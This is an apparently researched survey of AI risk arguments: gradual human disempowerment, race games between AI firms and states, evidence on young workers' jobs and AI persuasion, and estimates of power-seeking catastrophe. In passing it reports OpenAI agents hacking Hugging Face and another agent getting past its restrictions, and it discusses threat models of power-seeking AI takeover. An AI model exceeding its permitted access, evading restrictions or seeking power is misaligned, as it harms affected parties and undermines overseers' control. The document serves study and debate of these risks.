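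Governments have invested in education and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. A government that lived off taxes on AI companies would need them less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live off oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil. This suggests that institutions have a better chance of surviving the money if they are strong before it arrives.

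Ideas that ruined the communities that adopted them have tended to disappear with those communities. This crude safeguard would weaken if AI systems came to write, recommend and pass on most of what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example, a volatile persona called Sydney that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was slight, but the pattern spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

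People usually count on one of these systems to correct another. Suppose wages collapse and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This prevents poverty but weakens citizens' political influence, because they now depend on the government for money while the government no longer depends on them for revenue. The companies that pay the taxes can threaten to leave, so ministers have more reason to listen to them than to voters. Citizens who want to object must organise through news feeds and AI assistants that the same companies run.

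Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, and may even grow richer, but have little say over where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

AI systems that served their owners faithfully could warn them that humans were losing influence and help them resist it. This would help a great deal if people were losing influence only because they didn't notice, but competition could push them to automate even when they did. An honest adviser might tell a manager that automation is eroding human influence and also that the firm will go bankrupt if it refuses to automate. Both statements could be true, and the manager would probably automate. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about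 society as a whole, which can drift away from what people want even while every AI system does what its user asked.

Advisers also work for whoever owns or rents them. People with little money would have weaker advisers, and a faithful adviser to a company's shareholders would help them lobby against limits on the company. Even owning assets may not preserve power for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position.

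The aristocrats lost influence but did not starve, so their disempowerment was relative rather than absolute. Absolute disempowerment, in which people lose access to necessities such as food and energy, is hard to believe while people have aligned AI advisers, control governments and own most of the capital. The advisers could warn them years in advance, and voters would have an obvious reason to act. This objection is much weaker against relative disempowerment, because each step leaves people comfortable and they never have a clear moment to resist.

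AI could also help people act together. Forethought suggests that AI negotiators could share secrets with each other, reach a deal and then delete everything except its terms. This might let rival firms or countries agree to limits that none would accept alone. Whether this works depends on such tools arriving while ordinary people still have bargaining power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is also vague about how quickly humans would lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A slump in AI investment or a political backlash could interrupt it and give institutions time to adapt.

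Researchers could start by measuring the problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of output, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Governments could require people to make certain decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise their work in key sectors. But these measures all give up some economic benefit, so companies will look for ways around them and countries that adopt them alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Most of the remedies, as Chin observes, lie in how society uses AI and not in the models themselves, so progress depends on economists, political scientists and legislators.

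### The race as a game

Competition plays a part in both of these dangers, and it also gives AI developers a reason to cut back on safety. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a simple game to show when developers could agree to slow down. In each round of a race, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development. A company that develops safely earns 1.0 if its rival does too and 0.6 if its rival does not. A company that develops unsafely earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one. Unsafe development earns more in each round, but it adds to the risk that the company will lose everything at the end.

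*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the totals for companies that make the same choice throughout. The figures correspond to an average of nine rounds and a prize of 100 for the winner, which the companies split if they tie. If p is the chance that an always-unsafe company loses everything, each company can expect to earn:

| Own choice | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
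|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

If p is below about 0.13, both companies earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe. Between 0.13 and 0.515, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would earn more if both were safe, but each can gain by being unsafe while the other is safe, so a promise to be safe will not hold without enforcement. Above 0.92, each company earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does.

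When p is between 0.515 and 0.92, the race is what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each company does best by being safe if it trusts its rival to be safe, and by being unsafe if it doesn't, so both outcomes are stable. At p = 0.7, for example, a company facing a safe rival earns 59 by being safe and about 36 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 5.4 by being safe and about 20 by being unsafe. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how AI models behave in such dilemmas, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, but here the same race can be either, depending on the risk.

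In this game, a reckless company risks only its own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt its careful rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a race between two firms that share this risk. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed the safety level, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

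If both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows, it gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing at its expense. Let λ be the constant rate of disaster that would be as costly to the firms as the changing risk they would face by racing. Fudenberg and Koh find that:

- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint is not;
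- if λ lies between the two amounts, racing and restraint are both stable;
- if λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and constant racing is not.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the disaster rate is a constant 0.3 whenever capabilities exceed safety. If safety advances at half of full speed, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.0, and the firms race. If safety advances at 0.9 of full speed, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and constant racing is no longer stable. Faster safety research can therefore change firms' incentives as well as their products. But if the disaster rate grows in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety, racing can remain stable however fast safety advances.

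Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead while its new models stay hidden from its rival. In the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint may survive only if rivals learn about new models soon enough. Companies that want to slow down therefore have a selfish reason to let outsiders inspect their unreleased models.

Both games are simplified. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) states that its two-player model leaves out the many companies and smaller states that may take part. It also treats the pace of safety learning as given. Disagreement about the risk may matter even more, since a company that thinks λ is tiny will race however much its rivals fear the risk. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own lost profits, and any concern for everyone else would make restraint easier.

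In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. This suggests that each company may be willing to slow down if the others do. The evidence is weak, because a company can endorse restraint without giving up a lead. Critics also suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the established companies' profits.

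### Rivalry between states

Governments may find restraint harder than companies do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that pauses alone always becomes less secure by this measure, so every state cuts safety to the minimum. But the formula counts only relative capability and omits the risk that one catastrophe could ruin both sides. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that shared risk makes restraint possible. The prediction that states will cut safety to the minimum therefore holds only for governments that think such a catastrophe is unlikely.

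AI might also increase the risk of war by weakening nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side believing that it could strike back after an attack. It might help to find submarines and mobile missiles, improve missile defences or disable command systems. These uses remain speculative, but a government that feared them could act before any of them worked.

Suppose a government values the present balance of power at 100, domination by a rival at 0 and attacking now at 40. It would prefer to attack if it thought the chance of domination was above 60%. If the rival could guarantee the government a share of the future worth 20 even if it lost the race, it would prefer to attack only above 75%.

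Forethought proposes that the United States and China promise in advance that whichever of them wins the race to transformative AI will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. But the two governments would have to agree before the race is decided, because afterwards the winner would have no reason to offer the deal. Neither government has an obvious way to prove now that it would keep its promise.

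Fudenberg and Koh mention other proposals, which rely on threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres if it races ahead. Such a threat deters only if each side can see what the other is building. A government might also mistake an accident or a criminal attack for sabotage. In a military crisis it might have only minutes to identify the cause, whereas OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had hacked Hugging Face.

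Reducing these risks would depend largely on diplomats and intelligence agencies. They need ways to check what rivals are training without stealing it, reliable channels for explaining accidents, and agreements that keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. A remedy for one risk can also worsen another. Merging the leading AI projects would reduce the pressure to race, but it would give whoever ran the merged project far more power.

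### Decisions that alignment leaves open

Many people who worry about AI expect that a misaligned superintelligence would take control and make all other problems irrelevant, while people could ask an aligned one to solve them. Forethought accepts this argument for some problems, such as finding new drugs, where later AI systems would quickly surpass today's work.

The argument fails for problems that arise before superintelligence is available to help. A group that used moderately advanced AI to seize a government would control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power. Some opportunities to act also close early. Countries are now setting norms on autonomous weapons, and Forethought expects major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement has lasted nearly 60 years. Whoever first mines asteroids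 or builds solar power in space could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance, because the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output.

Advanced AI could also make institutions unusually hard to change. Two countries might build AI systems to enforce a treaty indefinitely, then be unable to leave it even if both came to regret it. A world government might write a constitution that no rival state could ever challenge.

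Acting early carries the same danger, because a bad rule adopted in ignorance could last as long as a good one. Forethought's best answer is to make some agreements temporary or conditional. For example, a limit on claiming resources in space might apply only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

Alignment also leaves open how people should treat digital minds, which are AI systems that might have experiences or interests that matter morally. An AI system could serve its owner perfectly and still suffer. Its behaviour would be a poor guide to whether it was suffering, because companies have reason to make AI companions seem to have feelings and to train other systems to deny having them. Forethought compares the possible result to the vast numbers of factory-farmed chickens that people have bred for productivity.

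Giving AI systems rights could be a serious mistake too. If every copy of a system had a vote, the system that copied itself fastest would win elections. Property rights might give AI systems less reason to seize power by force, but they could also speed up the gradual transfer of wealth and influence away from people. Forethought therefore wants philosophers and lawyers to work out which protections would be desirable and under what conditions, and does not recommend granting as many rights as possible. It also suggests rules that would not require agreement on which systems are conscious, such as a ban on simulating living people without their consent.

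## Harms that fall short of catastrophe

In 2016 Karnofsky ranked the effects of ordinary AI use, such as lost jobs and wider inequality, last among the dangers. Manipulation, surveillance, discrimination and dependence on systems that people can't check belong in the same class. Grey and Segerie call a harm catastrophic once it affects about 10% of the world's population. They note that the AI Incident Database already lists over 1,000 much smaller cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm.

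### How the harms arise

AI can cut employment in an occupation or increase it. Suppose AI lets six people do the work of ten. An employer of ten then needs four fewer staff, unless lower prices lead customers to buy two-thirds more. People who lose their jobs compete for work elsewhere, which holds down wages there, while more of the income goes to the owners of the business and of the AI. Pay gaps between workers can also widen, since a tool that replaces a trainee's tasks may make an experienced colleague more valuable.

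Surveillance used to take a lot of staff. A government could record millions of phone calls, but somebody had to listen to them. AI removes that limit, and some US prisons already use it to monitor inmates' calls.

Discrimination can spread in a similar way. A hiring tool trained on past decisions tends to repeat the preferences behind them, even without data on applicants' race or sex, because a postcode or school can hint at either. If hundreds of employers buy the same biased tool, it can reject the same person at all of them, whereas a biased manager affects only one firm.

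Dependence on AI makes the other harms harder to correct. To check an AI system's work, people need to know how to do it themselves, and fewer will know if they stop practising or if firms stop training beginners. Mistakes then last longer, and the system becomes harder to give up.

Incident reports show that these harms happen but not how often, because someone has to notice a problem and report it. Researchers have much better data on jobs and persuasion.

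### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI it grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed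 more, and base pay showed no similar change.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Employment of young workers fell in the occupations where people most often handed tasks over to Claude, but did not fall in the same way where they mostly used it for help with their own work. This difference suggests that AI contributed to the fall.

The result is much weaker after adjusting for education. In firms with records going back to 2018, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. That gap shrinks to 9.1 points after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Adjusting for remote work and interest rates as well leaves 8.0 points, a difference that chance could explain. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to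 AI. But AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Remote work is the main rival explanation, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home. A trainee at home is harder to supervise and learns less from colleagues, so an employer may prefer someone who already knows the work. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they looked at AI and remote work separately, exposure to either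 predicted a similar fall in the share of new hires going to junior workers, about 5 percentage points by 2025 for a large difference in exposure (two standard deviations). When they included both in one model, the effect of remote work remained, but most of AI's effect disappeared.

The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The evidence on pay is similar. According to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work but found no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

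Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work to the payroll data, the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. Lambert and Schindler studied how employers divided new hires between junior and senior workers up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people in work up to mid-2026. A sudden move to remote work in 2020 also doesn't easily explain a gap that was still widening six years later, unless employers adjusted very slowly. Remote work and AI could each explain part of the gap. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work put routine office tasks into digital form, so that AI could then take them over.

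*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used a US government household survey to study unemployment in the summer of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause.

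These findings don't contradict the payroll data. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop instead is outside the exposed occupations but is not unemployed. A household survey also reaches relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment. The evidence supports the view that office jobs have become harder for young people to get, but it doesn't establish how much of this is due to AI. The cause matters for policy. Lambert and Schindler think better management could solve most of the problems of training people remotely, whereas a decline caused by AI would call for more drastic measures.

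### Persuasion and public knowledge

AI could weaken public knowledge by producing persuasive claims faster than people can check them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive AI is, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

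Compared with the control group, the AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points. They beat every group of human persuaders, most of whom were competing for prizes of up to £1,000:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

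AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them chat with the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling when someone had misled them. Whoever builds and runs the model therefore has a large influence on how truthful its persuasion is.

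In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

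The participants were also paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a policy conversation, which few voters would do for a campaign. Even if each one-point shift in opinion shifted the vote by a point, a campaign that persuaded 5% of voters to have one such conversation would gain less than a tenth of a point months later. Daily use of the same chatbot is a bigger concern because repeated conversations might renew or add to the effect, though the experiments did not test this.

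### Whether these harms deserve priority

The main argument for working on lesser harms is that funders can find out whether the work succeeds. An auditor can give a hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, ask the company to fix any bias, and test the tool again within weeks. Nobody can run a comparable test of a policy meant to prevent an AI takeover, so a funder could waste money on it for years without knowing. Funders can also identify the people affected by present harms and ask them what would help. Work on these harms might strengthen the regulators and reporting systems that a larger emergency would require.

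The payroll data complicate this argument. If AI reduced young people's employment, it did so mainly by leading employers to hire fewer of them, and nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have been hired. Even with millions of records, economists disagree about the cause of the decline. Hidden bias and slow changes in public knowledge may be just as hard to trace.

Funders who favour catastrophic risks reply that unions, courts, universities and governments already work on unemployment and discrimination, and that voters push them to do more. This is a fair point about broad problems but a weaker one about narrow questions, such as how to keep a persuasive chatbot truthful. These funders also argue that less is at stake, although the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) placed false information among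 the five most severe AI risks.

Whether to prioritize a lesser harm depends on what a grant would achieve as well as on the stakes. Suppose that one harm is certain to kill 100,000 people and that a possible disaster has a 1% chance of killing 10 million. The expected loss is the same. If a grant could either prevent a tenth of the certain harm or reduce the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.999%, working on the certain harm would save 10,000 lives and working on the disaster would save 100 in expectation. But if the disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive, the same small reduction would save 80,000. The case for working on lesser harms is therefore strong when the alternative is a moderately large catastrophe that nobody knows how to prevent, and much weaker when the alternative is extinction.

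### Whether there is time to respond

Karnofsky's assumption that these harms would develop gradually has held up for the economy as a whole. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, the payroll data showed no widespread job losses. Even the gap among young workers widened by only four percentage points in the year to June 2026.

But a gradual harm leaves time to respond only if people notice it, agree on the cause and act before it becomes large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, and economists were still arguing about the cause a year later. Students are slow to adjust too, and many who graduated in 2026 had already chosen what to study when ChatGPT appeared, a few months after they started college. If AI is responsible for much of the gap, the warning came too late for some of them.

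AI's abilities can also change faster than its effects. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, yet recent ones beat world champion debaters. So far, businesses have adopted new systems slowly enough to give everyone else time to adapt. That delay would offer less protection if AI could do most office work cheaply and without much reorganisation. Governments could respond sooner, without first settling the argument about AI, if they agreed in advance on measures such as extra unemployment support when hiring falls below a set level.

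### Whether small harms could add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the division between lesser harms and catastrophes. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms weaken society over years until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. This collapse is sudden, unlike the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

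Societies repair damage, so a growing list of harms would not be enough to show that this is happening. Suppose AI does three units of damage to institutions every year. If people can repair two units a year, the damage reaches 50 units after 50 years and keeps growing, eventually leading to collapse. If they instead repair half of all the existing damage each year, it levels off at a tolerable three units.

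Evidence for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would therefore have to show that repair is falling behind the damage. Researchers could test whether places where AI has done more harm take longer than similar places to recover from a bank failure, a cyberattack or a disputed election. They could also test whether the harms reinforce one another. For example, people in towns that lost jobs to AI might become easier to mislead, and their trust in institutions might not return when the jobs did. Quick recoveries and harms that did not reinforce one another would count against the hypothesis.

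The persuasion study gives little support so far to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that small harms can build up to a collapse, since most of the effect disappeared within months. The fall in junior hiring fits the hypothesis better, whatever the cause, because a profession that trains few people for a decade can't quickly replace its experienced members. Neither result tests the whole sequence. If Kasirzadeh is right, work on present harms has some of the value of preventing a catastrophe, but a funder would still need to estimate how much a particular harm adds to the danger.

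### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Some critics also argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits.

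In one experiment, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms in any case. This is good evidence that frightening stories about the future don't make people stop caring about present harms.

The experiments are weaker evidence about the effects of years of media coverage, because participants read only a few headlines in a survey. They also did not measure what legislators, journalists or funders do. A person can worry about biased hiring and human extinction at the same time, but a legislature has limited time for debate and a foundation has limited money. To test for distraction in these institutions, researchers would need to track whether laws and grants aimed at present harms became less common as those aimed at extinction increased,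 after allowing for growth in the total.

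## Estimating how likely and how severe the risks are

Researchers can't estimate the probability of an AI takeover from past cases, as insurers do for house fires, because none has happened, so they have to rely on judgement. Some break an argument for catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply them. Others survey experts or run tournaments in which forecasters compete and argue. The estimates range from far below 1% to well over 50%, both because people disagree and because they are answering different questions.

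### Multiplying the steps of an argument

Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working at Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power nobody meant them to have and cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's potential. He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand what power would let them do.

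The argument has six steps, and the probability given for each assumes all the earlier ones hold. Open Philanthropy later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have 21 superforecasters review the report. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in contests to forecast events, usually a year or so away. The table compares their median estimates from 2023 with Carlsmith's.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
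|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
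| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Whole argument | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith multiplies his six probabilities to get his estimate: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't involve all six steps, such as the accidental release of a system nobody wanted to use. His estimate excludes misuse and all other AI risks that don't involve AI systems seeking power. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an earlier version of his work, warns that such narrow definitions can give readers a false sense of security unless someone also estimates the wider risk.

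Compared with Carlsmith, the superforecasters thought the systems were more likely to arrive and harder to make safe, but much less likely to do enormous damage. Carlsmith also expected smaller failures to give people some warning, and he thought companies would have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. But he doubted that every developer would be careful or that governments would coordinate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well people respond to warnings. The evidence on this from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI suspended some training after its agents hacked Hugging Face, but another of its agents got past its restrictions in September.

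The middle steps also depend on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes one. This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but it does not show by how much, since an unestablished claim can still be true. When Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's report, he gave the third step a probability of 0.1%, the fifth 0.5% and the whole argument 0.00002%. Another reviewer, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the overall risk above 77%, nearly four million times as high.

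Carlsmith's estimate was also unstable. It ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He suspected that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also knew that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, the same weakness Karnofsky had acknowledged in 2016.

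In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%. Greater confidence that advanced AI would arrive by 2070 probably can't explain the whole increase, because even raising that probability to 100% would bring the product only to about 8%.

### Whether splitting an argument lowers the answer

Multiplying estimates compounds small errors. If each of six estimates is 10% too low, their product is just over half of what it should be. Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect such estimates to be too low.

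People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who pictured AI doing a trillion dollars of damage despite years of warnings might decide that governments were less competent than they had thought, and raise their estimate for the next step. People may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain. If ten steps each have a 99% chance, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but someone who gives each step 90% will arrive at about 35%. The conclusion can also be true even if one of the steps is false.

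The superforecasters' answers suggest that these problems matter. Multiplying their six medians gives 0.2%, but their overall answer was 1%. This doesn't prove bias, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of each forecaster's own product. The wording of the question also affected their answers. When asked to assume that AGI arrived by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, though that question also covered another 130 years.

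Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method of multiplying the probabilities of each stage, which he had used to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. He accepts that the biases are real but thinks that going through the steps makes people notice obstacles and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. Online businesses predict how many visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each stage, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the final figure. However, a business has data on every stage and soon finds out if it is wrong, while someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has neither advantage.

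Carlsmith adds that stating a claim as a single step can hide how many things must happen for it to come true. He rewrote his argument in three steps, with chances of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he already knew which answer would be consistent. A better test would be to show each person one of the two versions, chosen at random.

Soares objected that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If avoiding catastrophe requires three successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 49%. Listing the conditions for catastrophe can give a different estimate from listing the conditions for survival, so a forecaster should try both and explain any large difference.

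Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, uses a range of probabilities for each step instead of a single number. He calculates a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. An average can be misleading when the probabilities are uncertain. If an argument has two steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, but three of the four are below 10%.

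A donor who cares about expected value should still use the average, most of which comes from the worst case. But if Bates is right about the shape of the uncertainty, research that shows which case is true could be very valuable.

### Surveying experts

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

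Other respondents answered a narrower question, about such a disaster happening because people could not control advanced AI systems, and their median was 10%. A disaster with one specified cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so the change in wording apparently doubled the median. Most of the researchers invited did not respond, and expertise in building AI gives those who did no special skill at predicting how societies will react to it. The survey is good evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but weak evidence that the probability of such a disaster is 5%.

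From September to November 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Participants assessed 24 risks over the five years to 2030, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing their own goals.

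For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Substantial" harm included up to 99 deaths or $100 million in losses, and "severe" harm up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy.

The experts first assumed that companies and governments would add no further safeguards against AI risks. They then assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario were:

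| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. It therefore overlaps with the category for weapons and cyberattacks.

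The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new safeguards were added. With new safeguards, five remained above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm at 12%, and inequality and unemployment at 11%. The chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI fell by eight percentage points to 9%. Every risk stayed at 5% or more.

The fall is encouraging, but Saeri and colleagues left the mitigations vague, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The largest risks also had the most room to fall. The study did not cover which measures would work or what they would cost, and a funder would need to know both.

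The ranking is less informative than it looks. Only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate the first risk from the fifth, and the uncertainty ranges for their chances of catastrophe overlap. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, the category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose it. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this measure but 20th for severity.

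The experts agreed more about who was exposed. They judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They gave most of the responsibility for protecting people to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other bodies that set rules, which they judged less vulnerable than users and the public.

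The word "catastrophic" also covers a wide range. Hurricane Katrina, which by Carlsmith's figure cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, would count as catastrophic under the study's financial test. Grey and Segerie set a far higher threshold, a tenth of the world's population, and even that falls short of an existential catastrophe. The study's 21.5% therefore does not conflict with Carlsmith's 5%. An expert who accepted both would think that most disasters costing $100 billion do not end human civilisation.

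Readers also can't add the risks together, because they are not independent. One cyberattack might count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and competitive dynamics at once. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure.

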